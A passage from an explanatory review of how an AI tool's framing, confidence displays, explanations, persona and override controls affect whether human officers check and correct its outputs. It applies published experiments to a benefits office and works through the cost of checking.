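Participants had only a name or a short story, and none used a system. An officer who has read a briefing and worked through fifty files has better information, so the name probably matters less to her. It is most likely to matter in her first days with the tool, and to colleagues who hear about the tool but never use it.

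The finding also suggests that the tool's name may explain some of the differences between other experiments' results, although nobody can tell how much from the published figures. Yin and colleagues told people about a "model", Barg-Walkow and Rogers studied an "automated aid", and Vicente and Matute used an "AI". An office that compares two introductions should use the same name for the tool in both.

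Beliefs about what an AI is trying to do can have a similar effect. *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI* (Guidi, Reina and colleagues, 2025) reports that Pataranutaporn and colleagues led people to hold different beliefs about an AI's inner motives. These beliefs significantly changed how trustworthy, empathetic and effective people found the AI. This is an example of *priming*, in which earlier information affects how people see what comes next. The beliefs concern the tool's purpose, one of the three bases of trust that Lee and See name. A human-like interface can also suggest motives, but that is a matter of design.

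More general texts about AI seem to have much less effect. Guidi and colleagues had 280 Italians read one of three texts: a history of AI, an account of its technical abilities, or a recipe for tiramisu. The participants then imagined using AI tools in healthcare, insurance and personal relationships, and rated each on a seven-point scale. Neither text about AI raised trust significantly compared with the recipe. Willingness to follow a tool's output averaged 4.25 after the history, 4.51 after the technical text and 4.30 after the recipe, and none of these differences was significant.

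People's existing views mattered more. Those with a more positive attitude to AI gave higher ratings on every question, and everyone trusted tools for insurance more than tools for relationships. Adding a page about the progress of AI to a briefing is therefore unlikely to change much. But the tools were imaginary, so Guidi and colleagues could not observe whether people would have relied on them, or whether they would have done so in the right cases.

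### The belief that AI helps

Many people start out believing that an AI will improve their work. To isolate the effects of that belief, researchers have adapted the medical *placebo*, a treatment with no active ingredient, by telling people that an AI was helping them when there was none.

In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) asked people to rearrange jumbled letters into words. In their first experiment, with 255 participants after exclusions, one group heard that nothing would adjust the difficulty of the puzzles. A second group heard that a system would make them easier after wrong answers and harder after right ones. A third heard that an AI would read their stress from their webcam and adjust the puzzles to it. In fact, everybody got the same 20 puzzles in random order.

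People who believed that the system responded to their errors expected to do better than people without a system, and afterwards still thought they had. The webcam story had no significant effect on either judgement. The groups did not differ significantly in the share of puzzles they solved (71% with the error story, 68% with the webcam story and 71% with no system).

The second experiment was a better test of the webcam story because each of its 75 participants did 40 puzzles with the supposed AI and 40 without it. They expected to solve 24.4 with it and 21.1 without it, but actually solved about 24.5 and 24.3. On average, their forecast for the AI was accurate, but they underestimated how well they would do alone. Afterwards, they still believed that the AI had helped.

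Experience did not correct the belief because participants could not see what would have happened without the system. In the first experiment, both groups that supposedly had a system agreed more than the control group that the puzzles had adapted well. Kosch and colleagues suggest that an easy puzzle right after an error may have looked like confirmation. Officers are in a similar position if they never work on a comparable set of files without the software. If they report in a staff survey that it makes them more accurate, their manager learns something about the software's reputation but very little about its value.

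Those experiments provide no direct evidence about over-reliance, because the sham AI produced no output that anyone could accept or override. People with higher expectations solved more puzzles, with a correlation of 0.25 in the first experiment, but that may be because people who are good at word puzzles expect to do well.

A bad description might counteract an unearned good reputation. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same*, tested this with 64 people who had to identify letters that flashed on a screen. Half read that an AI was reliable and had improved earlier users' performance and reduced their stress. The other half read that it was unreliable and risky, and had made performance worse and stress higher. Everyone did 200 trials with the AI supposedly on and 200 with it supposedly off, but again there was no AI.

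Both groups thought they did better with the AI. On average, participants estimated 142 correct answers with it on and 130 with it off. Kloft and colleagues call this an *AI performance bias* and conclude that it persists even when the AI is described negatively. Participants were only 7 milliseconds faster and 0.7 percentage points more accurate when they believed the AI was on.

However, the experiment was too small to show that the negative description had no effect. The description didn't make people pessimistic about the AI, but it may well have made them less optimistic. The best estimate is that it lowered their rating of how much the AI helped by almost half a point on a seven-point scale, with a margin of error from no effect to a drop of a full point.

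A follow-up with 90 people online suggests that some of them hadn't taken in the description. All of them read the negative version and answered questions about it, but only one of the two groups had to answer correctly before continuing.

| Expected effect of the AI | No need to pass the check | Had to pass the check |
|---|---|---|
| Overall performance (4 = no difference) | 5.11 | 4.59 |
| Speed (50 = no difference) | 70 | 61 |
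| Extra correct answers | about 20 | about 3 |

Making sure that people understood the description roughly halved their optimism about performance and speed, and nearly removed their optimism about correct answers. People who had just confirmed they understood that an AI made its users worse still expected to be faster with it.

So a warning to benefits officers has to counter what they already believe about AI. If they assume that the software is wrong 1% of the time, a general warning might triple their estimate and still leave it below the 5% at which checking is worthwhile. Asking officers to answer a few questions about the warning is an easy way to make it stronger. Kloft and colleagues measured expectations, though, which are only the first step toward changing behavior. Vicente and Matute's disclaimer somewhat reduced how many wrong recommendations people accepted, so a warning can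 be useful even if people remain fairly hopeful about the tool.

### Endorsements and selling points

The officer's manager might try to build trust by telling her that someone competent has checked the tool. Zysk and colleagues tested several such messages with 181 people who played team leaders filling a vacancy. For each of three applicants, participants rated how well the person fitted the job, saw a recommendation from a fictional AI and gave a final rating. The researchers measured how much the recommendation changed the rating, using a score called the weight of advice (0 if people ignore the advice, 1 if they adopt it).

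| What participants were told | Average weight of advice |
|---|---|
| The recommendation comes from the AI | 0.06 |
| They can set the AI's priorities first | 0.30 |
| A colleague used the AI to reach the recommendation | 0.25 |
| An experienced colleague has verified the AI's recommendations | 0.33 |

Only the verification message differed significantly from the plain recommendation (p = .011, against a threshold of .0125, corrected for multiple comparisons). Use was only slightly higher with this message than when people could set priorities, which had no effect on what the AI recommended. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that an endorsement increases use, but none that it does so more than dummy controls do.

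Even the first conclusion is tentative. The weights varied widely within each group, with a standard deviation of 0.64 around the average of 0.06. The main test also has 183 degrees of freedom, but 181 people in four groups should give 177, so the test seems to have used a different set of participants from the one described.

Zysk and colleagues describe the greater use as a benefit, but that depends on how good the recommendations were, and the researchers wrote them in advance without scoring them. In an office, relying more on an output is reasonable if a colleague really has checked it, because fewer errors remain, but the same endorsement produces over-reliance if the colleague only glanced at it.

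A colleague's endorsement can leave more errors than no endorsement. Suppose the software gets 100 of 1,000 files wrong. An officer who checks every file and catches 80% of the errors leaves 20. If a colleague checks and approves the files first, she may assume that he also caught 80%, expect errors in only 2% of the files, and skip her own check. But if he hurried because he expected her to check after him, and caught only half of the errors, 50 remain. The example is invented, but a manager can test for the problem by planting errors in files that carry a colleague's approval.

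Zysk and colleagues mention earlier work in which users wanted independent certificates for a whole system, and propose comparing these with verification of individual outputs. Their experiment did not measure how closely people read the applications, so it does not show whether an endorsement makes people less vigilant. The rule for when a check is worthwhile suggests that a certificate would make them less vigilant if it lowered the error rate they expect below the break-even point. Relaxing their checks would be a mistake if the certifier tested the software on cases unlike the office's own.

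Vendors also praise a tool's features. Strunk, Nissen and Smolnik (2025), in *The Effect of Framing AI Characteristics on Trust and Reliance*, had 592 people make consumer decisions about electricity tariffs whose prices change over time. They described the AI's autonomy and learning ability in either positive or negative terms, without changing the facts. Describing its learning ability positively raised trust, and people who trusted the AI more also relied on it more. Describing its autonomy positively lowered reliance, and trust did not account for the drop.

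A vendor who boasts that software "decides on its own" may therefore put officers off using it, even if a questionnaire finds their trust unchanged. The claim that "it learns from every case" carries the opposite risk, because an officer could reasonably conclude that the software will not repeat an error she has corrected, and stop looking for it. If the office's version does not learn from corrections, the manager should tell her so. Strunk and colleagues studied consumers choosing tariffs for themselves, and their findings about reliance do not show whether those consumers chose better tariffs.

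### When people know that the tool is good

All of these messages can give a tool a better reputation than it deserves. Dell'Acqua examined whether a deserved good reputation can also do harm. He argues that people who know a tool is accurate stop making an effort, so a better tool can lead to worse decisions.

The figures for the benefits office illustrate how this could happen. If the software is wrong 10% of the time, checking saves time overall, and an officer who catches 80% of the errors lets 2% through. If an update cuts the error rate to 4%, checking no longer saves time, so she stops and all 4% get through. The final decisions are then worse even though the software has improved. This is not necessarily a bad outcome, because the expected time per file falls from 3 minutes (2 of checking and 1 of later repairs) to 2 minutes, all of it repairs. It is bad if the repair time leaves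 out the harm a wrong decision does to the household.

In Dell'Acqua's mathematical model, people who underestimate the tool make better decisions than people who judge it correctly, because they check more often. But the model assumes that anyone who checks always finds the right answer, so nobody overrides a correct output by mistake and a bad reputation can do no harm.

To test the argument, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters and asked each to decide which of 44 job applicants to interview, based only on mathematical ability. He could score their decisions because the applications came from an international survey of adults who had taken a maths test. One group of recruiters had no AI. The others had AI recommendations that were right about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of the time, depending on the group.

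The instructions described each tool differently. Recruiters with the 85% tool read that it had been performing "very well", that the company was "very pleased" with the candidates and that it had made "a few mistakes". Those with the 75% tool read "well", "pleased" and "some mistakes" instead. Both groups also learned their tool's accuracy and that its mistakes concerned close calls. They then practised on eight applications with the tool and found out after each whether they had decided correctly. The results come from the next 32 applications, on which they got no feedback, and cover the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check.

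| AI's accuracy | Recommendations followed | Time per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20 seconds | 72% |
| About 75% | 53% | 30 seconds | 75% |
| About 85% | 74% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| Over 99% | 85% | 19 seconds | 85% |

*(Estimates adjusted for recruiters' characteristics.)*

Recruiters with the weaker tool spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% tool. They did not click on significantly more sections, so they seem to have thought longer about much the same information. Experienced recruiters accounted for much of the extra time.

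The effect on decisions is less clear. The two groups were almost equally likely to be right (p = .52). Dell'Acqua's claim that the weaker tool led to better decisions rests on a second measure, a ten-point score that also counts how confident recruiters were in each decision. The group with the weaker tool averaged 7.37 on that score and the other group 7.16, which is at the edge of significance (p = .05 or .06, depending on the adjustments). The extra effort may have improved recruiters' sense of when they were right but not their accuracy.

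*Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024), a critique of the experiment, points out that the 85% tool would have done better alone, because recruiters brought its accuracy down to 74%. On this reading, they were paying attention and would have done better by intervening less. Results from the group with the nearly perfect tool support this reading. Those recruiters had read that the tool was right more than 99% of the time, yet they rejected about 15% of its recommendations, nearly always wrongly.

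For every 100 recommendations from the 85% tool, recruiters overrode about 26 and ended with 74 right decisions, so they must have overridden about 8 of the 15 wrong recommendations and 18 of the 85 right ones. The same calculation for the 75% tool gives about 24 of the 25 wrong recommendations and 23 of the 75 right ones. It would be extraordinary for people who were right only 72% of the time without help to catch so many of the tool's errors. The tool may have been less accurate on those 32 applications than its overall figure, or one of the averages may be off. Until someone resolves this, the experiment is good evidence that recruiters took more time over a tool they knew was weaker, but poor evidence that they were better at judging its recommendations.

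The study also can't separate the effect of a tool's reputation from the effect of its quality, because the description and the recommendations changed together. In eight practice cases, a recruiter would see about two errors from the weaker tool and one from the better tool. Collins adds that the adjectives and the percentages changed together. He guesses that 75% and 85% mean much the same to most people and that any effect came from the words. Yin and colleagues did find that stated accuracy affects how people use a model, but the figures they used were further apart.

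Collins suggests giving people the better tool with the weaker tool's description, apart from the accuracy figure. If people then spent more time on its recommendations and caught more of its errors, an office could keep its best software and praise it less. The phrase "some mistakes for candidates that were close calls" is as true of the 85% tool as the phrase "a few mistakes" is. The office would also have to count how many correct recommendations people overrode, since in this experiment those overrides did more damage than the errors that recruiters missed.

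## How the interface changes checking and overriding

The officer is introduced to the tool once, and the effect of that introduction may fade as she uses it, but she sees the screen for every case. The screen's designer decides whether she sees the proposed amount before or after she reads the pay slips, whether a percentage or an explanation appears beside the amount, and how many clicks she needs to change it. These choices can affect how likely she thinks an error is in a particular file and how much effort checking and overriding each take.

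### Judging before or after the tool

In public offices that use such tools, the system usually gives its assessment first, and an official then confirms or changes it without having to state a judgement of her own. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) suspected that this order leads to *anchoring*, the tendency to start from the first figure one sees and adjust it too little. For example, an officer who sees the system's figure of $2,000 before she adds up the pay slips may stop checking once her total is close to it.

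In one study, 150 people in Spain read three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that pointed to guilt or to innocence. A fictional AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low, and its rating of the last case contradicted the witnesses. One group saw the AI's rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement. The other group gave their own judgement first and then confirmed or changed the AI's rating. People could answer "high", "medium" or "low".

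| The case that the AI got wrong | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement correct | 66% | 37% |
| Correct when confirming or changing the AI's rating | 43% | 34% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong rating | 14% | 20% |

The large difference in people's own judgements is unsurprising, because those who judged first had not yet seen the wrong rating. Once they saw it, many of them abandoned a correct answer, and the two groups no longer differed significantly (p = .256). Few people accepted the wrong rating outright, but nearly half of each group settled on "medium", which was also wrong. A benefits officer might make a similar error by halving a proposed cut that she suspected was a mistake. A count of wrong outputs accepted in full would not include such errors.

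A second experiment, with 260 Spanish speakers and nine cases, had much the same result. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who judged first put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, and people who had already seen the AI's rating put it at 28. But when they were confirming or changing the AI's ratings, 31% of those who had judged first and 30% of the others corrected all three of its wrong ratings.

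Agudo and colleagues propose that a person should decide first, the AI should then give a second opinion, and another person or a committee should settle any disagreement. The last step is essential because the change of order improves only the first judgement, which is lost if the person can overwrite it after seeing the AI's opinion. Berger and colleagues' alternative, in which a person and an AI judge independently, also preserves that judgement. This requires a full judgement on every case and a second person's time on the disputed ones.

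### Cognitive forcing

Asking people for their own judgement first is an example of *cognitive forcing*, a design that interrupts quick acceptance so that people have to think about the case. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) also proposed making people wait before the AI's suggestion appears, or showing it only if they ask for it. In their experiment, people had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal and replace it with something similar that contained less. When the AI was wrong, people who had answered first did better and followed its suggestion less often than people who saw it straight away, though they still followed some of its wrong suggestions.

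The people who had to answer first also tended to report less trust in the AI. One likely reason people dislike the design is that the officer feels the delay in every file, including the many where the tool was right, but may never learn which errors the delay helped her catch. People answering a satisfaction survey would therefore tend to prefer the design that lets more errors through.

The benefit is also less certain than it once seemed. In *Not All Trust is the Same* (2026), Spillner, Ringe and colleagues had 298 people imagine working in a university's student support office. Participants saw the grades, family background and tuition debts of 15 students and had to predict whether each would graduate or drop out. An AI's prediction was right for 11 of the 15. Some participants saw the AI's prediction immediately (one step), while others had to make their own first (two steps). Half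 of each group also saw an explanation.

People in the two-step groups were more likely to accept the AI's wrong predictions, with odds about 1.6 times as high as in the one-step groups (p = .001). If people in the one-step groups accepted half of the wrong predictions, those in the two-step groups would accept about 61%. The two-step groups also took longer over the whole study, an average of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.8.

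Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had put effort into a first answer were more open to the AI's suggestion. Alternatively, people may have become more certain of their own mistakes. Someone who predicts that a student will graduate, and then sees the AI predict the same, has two apparently independent opinions and little reason to look again. The published figures do not separate people who gave up a right answer from people whose wrong answer the AI confirmed. Everyone also saw the same four wrong AI predictions, so the result may depend on those students' records.

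Task difficulty may partly explain why the experiments' results differed. In the student task, people were right 67% of the time before they saw the AI's prediction, and the AI was right 73% of the time, so their first answer gave them little reason to reject the AI's. Making a first judgement should protect people better when they have knowledge that the tool lacks. Veterinary radiologists probably do, and in an earlier study that Spillner and colleagues describe, those who judged an image first agreed with the AI less often. That study did not establish whether the recommendations they rejected were wrong.

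Spillner and colleagues recommend using two steps during system design to learn where people and the AI differ, and perhaps one step in daily use. They also mention asking for a first judgement only when the AI's confidence is low. That would save time but would not protect against errors the AI makes with high confidence.

### Displayed confidence

Many tools show a *confidence score*, their own estimate of the chance that a particular output is right. The score is *calibrated* if outputs marked 80% are right 80% of the time. A calibrated score gives the officer a separate error rate for each file, rather than one overall rate. If a file is worth checking only when the chance of error is above 5%, she can skip outputs marked higher than 95%. But if the tool overstates its confidence by ten points, an output marked 97% has a 13% chance of being wrong, and she skips a check she should have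 made.

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when an AI's stated confidence doesn't match its accuracy. In each of two experiments, 126 people decided whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They gave an answer, saw an AI's answer with a confidence score, and gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. People practised on ten photos and then did 30 more without learning which answers were right.

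In the first experiment, nobody told people whether the scores were accurate. In the second, before the practice began, people read whether their AI was underconfident, calibrated or overconfident, and after each practice photo they learned whether they had been right.

| Average confidence (true accuracy 70%) | Extra information | Recognised that the score was too low or too high | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy from the AI |
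|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 29% | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | No | – | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | No | 26% | 70% | 7.2 points |
| 60% | Yes | 76% | 45% | 7.0 points |
| 70% | Yes | – | 59% | 12.5 points |
| 80% | Yes | 74% | 46% | 8.0 points |

Without help, most people took the AI's confidence scores at face value. People using the overconfident AI followed too much of its wrong advice, and people using the underconfident AI rejected too much of its right advice. Both groups improved only a little more than half as much as people who saw the same answers with calibrated scores. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the three groups, so a trust questionnaire would not have revealed the problem.

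The extra information helped most people recognise a misleading score, but it did not improve their final answers. People who learned that the AI was overconfident adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but also fewer of its right ones. Those who learned that it was underconfident should have relied on it more, because it was more accurate than its scores suggested. Instead, they trusted its predictions less than people in the first experiment who had not been told this did, and adopted its advice about as often. They seem to have taken the information mainly as a sign that something was wrong with the AI.

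The message itself may have contributed. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that reports 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, but the real gap was 10. People who took the example as a guide would have corrected too much. The informed and uninformed people were also in separate experiments, and the informed people received feedback as well as the message, so the effect of the message alone is unknown.

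It is better for an office to correct bad scores than to warn officers about them. The office can group past outputs by the score displayed, have auditors find what share of each group was right, and display that share instead. If 280 of 400 flags marked "90%" were right, the screen should show 70%. The office has to repeat this after an update, and it needs enough audited cases at each score level. The correction makes each score accurate on average, but it cannot help officers tell right outputs from wrong ones if both get the same scores.

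In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) corrected an AI's scores in this way before showing them to participants. The 1,501 American participants each judged whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. For each statement, they saw the probability of truth according to GPT-4o, a language model, and a link to a Google search. They earned money for correct answers and saw the right answer after each statement.

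People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a 100% chance of being true than when it gave a 50% chance. This roughly matches the rule for worthwhile checks, and people spent more time where their effort helped most. When the AI's estimate was 50%, they were right 62% of the time, so their judgment improved on the AI's. When the estimate was below about 33% or above about 69%, they would have done better by following it. They checked these statements less but still overrode the AI too often.

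Agarwal and colleagues attributed this almost entirely to people's overconfidence in their own information, and found little sign that they distrusted the AI. Of the statements people declared certainly false, 29% were true, and 16% of those they declared certainly true were false. The conclusion that distrust played little part is less certain than the behaviour itself, because it comes from a model of how people combine evidence that the researchers had not planned in advance. If it is right, another message about how good the tool is will do little to help officers who override too often. Telling them how many of their own overrides turned out to be correct might do more, although the experiment did not test this.

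A second stage of the experiment compared five designs, with each person judging eight statements under each.

| What people saw | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|
| No AI estimate | 68.9% |
| One of three levels of probability | 72.5% |
| The exact probability | 72.3% |
| The exact probability, for uncertain statements only | 74.9% |
| No estimate, and uncertain statements only | 74.7% |

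*(In the last two designs, the AI alone decided the statements it was more certain about. Had it decided all of them, 73.3% would have been correct.)*

A display with three levels worked as well as exact percentages, which is useful for a crowded screen. The levels appeared as average probabilities, not as coloured lights, so the experiment did not test whether red and green have their own effect.

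Results were best when confident outputs took effect without review. For a benefits office, this would be a much bigger step than changing the display, because nobody would check those files for errors. The experiment also counted every mistake equally, while a wrongful cut may harm a household far more than an overpayment harms the office. The best division of work also depends on the tool. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, people would still judge some of the statements but would add almost nothing to the accuracy of the AI alone. They based this on how people behaved with the older model's estimates and did not test new participants.

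### Explanations

Whether an explanation helps the officer see if an output is right depends on what it contains. In the student experiment, the software highlighted the three facts in a student's record that best supported the AI's prediction. It did this for every prediction, including the wrong ones. For example, if the AI wrongly predicted that a student would not drop out, the software might have highlighted the student's good first-semester grades and lack of debts.

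Such an explanation gives reasons to accept the output. Because every output gets one, it can make both right and wrong outputs seem more plausible. People then need stronger evidence before they override the tool, but are no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. They may also rely on the explanation instead of checking the evidence. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, people who saw a written explanation were less likely to open all the documents.

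The explanations in the student experiment had no significant effect on how often people accepted the AI's predictions, right or wrong. They raised average stated trust among people who made their own prediction first (3.34 out of 5 with explanations, 3.20 without) but lowered it among people who saw the AI's prediction immediately (3.09 with, 3.25 without). An office that tests an explanation in one sequence of screens and introduces it in another could therefore be wrong about whether it will raise or lower officers' trust.

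An explanation is more useful if it makes errors quick to find. If the benefits software counts one pay slip twice, the explanation "Income is high for a household of this size" leaves the officer with the whole check to do. "Income of $2,000: slips of 3, 10, 10 and 17 March" lets her spot the repeated date in seconds. If the list of slips cuts a busy-day check from 5 minutes to 1.5, and she catches errors equally often, the break-even error rate for checking falls from 12.5% to just under 4%. She then has a reason to check a tool that is wrong 10% of the time, even under heavy load.

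But an easy check can be incomplete. The list of dates does not reveal a slip that the software failed to read, and an officer who has looked at the list may feel that she has checked the income.

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) summarises earlier experiments that fit this account. Explanations can increase reliance on an AI tool without improving the decisions people and the tool make together, and their value depends on how much effort they take to use. Access to sources may help people identify wrong answers from a language model, but citations can also raise trust even when the cited source gives little support.

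An office can also explain the tool once, when introducing it, instead of adding information to the screen. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, studied both approaches in a simulated task where people had to avoid collisions at sea with the help of an imperfect aid. In one experiment, telling people which features of the situation the aid used led them to follow it more and perform better. In another, showing confidence estimates next to each recommendation brought no benefit.

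The instructions may have worked because people who knew which features the aid used also knew which it did not, and so could recognise the situations it handled badly. Another possible reason is that people followed a useful aid more often overall, which would improve performance even if they were no better at telling when it was wrong. The experiments tested instructions and on-screen estimates separately, so they do not show that instructions are better. An office could still start with instructions, since officers have to read them only once. For the benefits software, a sentence such as "The tool reads pay slips and rent receipts but not letters from employers" would do.

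Pharmer and colleagues also found that people followed the aid less on harder problems. The aid was less reliable on those problems, so people trusted it less. Trust and compliance were only weakly related in both experiments.

### Names, faces and tone

Designers sometimes give a tool a human name or face to make people more comfortable with it. Waytz and colleagues (2014) found that people trusted an automated car more when it had a name, a gender and a voice. In a study by Pak and colleagues (2012), people trusted a diabetes app more when it showed a picture of a doctor than when it showed a picture of gears.

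Giving the AI a human face did not help in a recruitment task. In *Designing Human-AI Systems*, Sánchez Olszewski (2024) asked British and American participants to decide which of 15 business graduates to invite to an interview. Each application came with a predicted probability of success. Some participants received it from "Maya", with a photograph of a woman, others from "ZAX-D2", with a picture of a humanoid robot, and others simply from "AI".

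Among all 749 people who finished, those with Maya agreed with the prediction 1.9 percentage points less often than those with the plain AI, and those with the robot 2.3 points less often. Neither difference was significant. The difference between Maya and the plain AI reached 4 points and became significant (p = .039) only among the people who passed both attention checks, about half of the total.

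That only weakly supports the paper's conclusion that a human-like identity reduces agreement. The analysis included twelve comparisons, and one result at that level could easily be chance. The version people saw may also have affected whether they noticed the checks. In this smaller group, the robot had nearly the same disadvantage as Maya, so if the effect is real, it may come more from giving the tool any character than from making it human. Sánchez Olszewski suggests that the picture of a doctor in the diabetes app implied relevant expertise, which Maya's photograph did not.

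The experiment also varied whether the screen showed a probability of success, the matching probability of failure, or both. This made no significant difference to agreement. People also had grades and work experience to go by, which may have made the wording less important.

None of these experiments shows whether a human-like tool makes people better or worse at catching its errors, because they measured trust or agreement rather than which outputs people accepted. There is even less evidence on politeness. A courteous tool might make disagreement feel rude, or might make it easier by inviting correction, but neither effect has the experimental support that the effect of presentation order has. An office that has no other reason to give its tool a name and a face can leave them out.

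Tone matters most in language models, which can phrase the same answer as a certainty or a guess. Biswas and Lin note that, in experiments, expressions of uncertainty can change how much people rely on an answer. To study this outside the laboratory, they took 489,283 pairs of an AI's answer and the user's next message from two collections of real conversations, and used a language model to sort the messages. In about three quarters of the pairs, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. The user asked for evidence or confirmation ("checking") or disputed the answer ("challenging") in 28.7% of these, and carried on in the rest.

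The study is observational and did not assign users to hedged or confident answers, so a cue and a reaction may occur together because both are more common with difficult questions. The conversations also don't show whether users clicked links or searched elsewhere, so someone who verified an answer in another window and then moved on would count as accepting it.

Users were slightly more likely to check or challenge an answer, rather than accept it, when it was hedged with expressions of uncertainty. The ratio of checking to accepting was 1.10 times as high for hedged answers as for unhedged ones, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 1.04 times as high. For example, if 10 users checked an unhedged answer for every 80 who accepted it, 11 would check a hedged one for every 80 who accepted it. In conversations about technical problems, users checked hedged answers more but challenged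 them less, perhaps because a statement like "this may be a driver problem" gives them less to dispute and more to ask about.

Other cues were more strongly associated with checking and challenging. After a partial refusal, the ratio of checking to acceptance was 1.83 times as high, and the ratio of challenging to acceptance was 2.09 times as high. Users also checked and challenged answers with web links more often. But the eleven answer features the study measured predicted the user's next message only a little better than chance. The conversation's topic, purpose and length so far predicted it somewhat better. Checking and challenging were also concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of the longer ones, users questioned at least 70% of the answers. An office should not expect a change of wording to make a trusting user sceptical.

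Designers may find it most useful that about 32% of the answers referred to research, reports, experts or other authorities, but only 1.3% contained a web address. In a small audit, the software that detected these references was right in about two thirds of cases. If we count only that share, answers that referred to an authority still outnumbered those with a web address by about 16 to 1. Users may have seen more evidence than this, because some interfaces display sources that the saved conversations may have lost.

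"According to payroll records, income was $2,000" sounds better supported than "Income was $2,000", but the officer can't check it any faster. The phrase may make her think an error is less likely, which would make her less likely to check a false claim. It is worth including if the words "payroll records" link to the record.

### The controls for overriding

Once the officer suspects an error, she still has to act on it, and many screens make accepting the tool's answer easier than overriding it. The tool's amount may already be in the payment field, which makes it the *default*, the answer that stands if she does nothing. Changing it may take extra clicks, a written reason or a colleague's approval.

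RisCanvi is a system that estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. According to Agudo and colleagues, officials can confirm its rating with one button or change it with another, and a different person has to approve any change. Officials disagree with the rating only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend.

These figures do not show that the approval step is to blame. The 18% applies only to high-risk ratings, and most of the other ratings may be right. Officials usually do not see that figure, so they may not know how often a high rating is wrong. In the two experiments modelled on RisCanvi, people also could confirm a rating with a button but had to take a longer route to change it, yet most of them changed the ratings that were wrong. Everyone in those experiments had the same buttons, so the results cannot show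 how much the buttons mattered.

There is little direct evidence on override controls. None of the experiments on order, confidence, explanations or appearance compared an easy override with a difficult one while keeping the rest of the screen the same. The argument below is therefore inferred from the effort that overriding takes, and an office should test it before relying on it.

Let *r* be the chance, in the officer's view after a check, that the output is wrong. Overriding a wrong output saves *L*, overriding a right one costs *W*, and the override itself takes *k*, all in minutes of work. Overriding pays when

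*r* × *L* > (1 − *r*) × *W* + *k*

or, rearranged, when

*r* > (*W* + *k*) / (*L* + *W*)

Suppose an uncaught error takes 50 minutes to fix, as before, and a mistaken override takes 10. If overriding itself takes no time, the officer should do it when she thinks the output has at least a 17% chance of being wrong. If she has to spend 5 minutes writing a reason, the threshold rises to 25%. If she has to spend 20 minutes getting a colleague's approval, it rises to 50%.

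Friction also discourages checking, because finding an error is worth less if correcting it is expensive. On a normal day, when a check takes 2 minutes and catches 80% of errors, the belief at which checking breaks even becomes

2 / [0.8 × (50 − *k*)]

The error rate above which an officer would check the tool is 5% if overriding it requires no extra step, 5.6% if it requires a written reason and 8.3% if it requires a colleague's approval. An officer who thinks that the tool is wrong 7% of the time would check under the first two controls but not the third. Including mistaken overrides, which the formula leaves out, would raise all three figures. If an office required approval to prevent careless overrides, its officers could stop opening the pay slips.

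Requiring a reason can still be worth the extra effort where people override too readily. It might have stopped some of the overrides by Dell'Acqua's recruiters, who had a nearly perfect tool. It might also help people tell the tool's errors from its correct advice, if writing the reason makes them return to the evidence. Someone has to look at the file to write "The slip of 10 March appears twice", but can write "I disagree with the tool" without looking. The wording of the field probably matters, because a general duty to justify decisions did not significantly change people's checking or choices in the experiment by Kupfer and colleagues.

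If officers have to defend every override but no acceptance, they may also reasonably conclude that the office prefers acceptance, whatever the manager said in the introduction. Asking for a short reason either way removes that signal but adds work to every case. Over a long queue, officers may start to paste in the same phrase, much as people may click through repeated approval prompts. A compromise that takes less work is to ask officers to enter the one fact that matters, such as the total of the pay slips, before they can accept or override. This combines cognitive forcing with a control, and it leaves a record that the office can compare with the tool's figure.

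An office can test such a form against the old controls as it would compare two introductions, by using planted errors and outputs that auditors know to be right. If officers with the new form override fewer right outputs and just as many wrong ones, they have become better at telling the two apart. If they override fewer of both, the form has only made overriding harder.

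## How expertise changes the effect

A benefits officer with twenty years' experience and one who has just started may receive the same briefing. They differ most obviously in how well they know the task, which here means the benefit rules and the paperwork. They may also differ in what they know about AI in general and how long they have used this particular tool.

Knowledge of the task mainly makes checks quicker and more likely to succeed. Knowledge of AI mainly changes how often an officer expects a tool to be wrong before she has seen its work. Experience with the tool lets her judge it by its record and may teach her which files it gets wrong. The table uses the earlier rule to show whether a check is worth the time for each of three hypothetical officers, again assuming that an uncaught error loses 50 minutes.

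| Officer | Errors a check catches | Cost of a check | Error rate above which checking pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 90% | 1 minute | 2.2% |
| New | 50% | 6 minutes | 24% |
| New, with a written checking procedure | 70% | 2.5 minutes | 7.1% |

If the manager says that one output in ten is wrong and everybody believes it, the experienced officer has good reason to check, but the new officer does not. Her check would take six minutes and save an average of two and a half. A stronger warning would help her less than a quicker and more reliable way to check.

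### Experts who receive wrong advice

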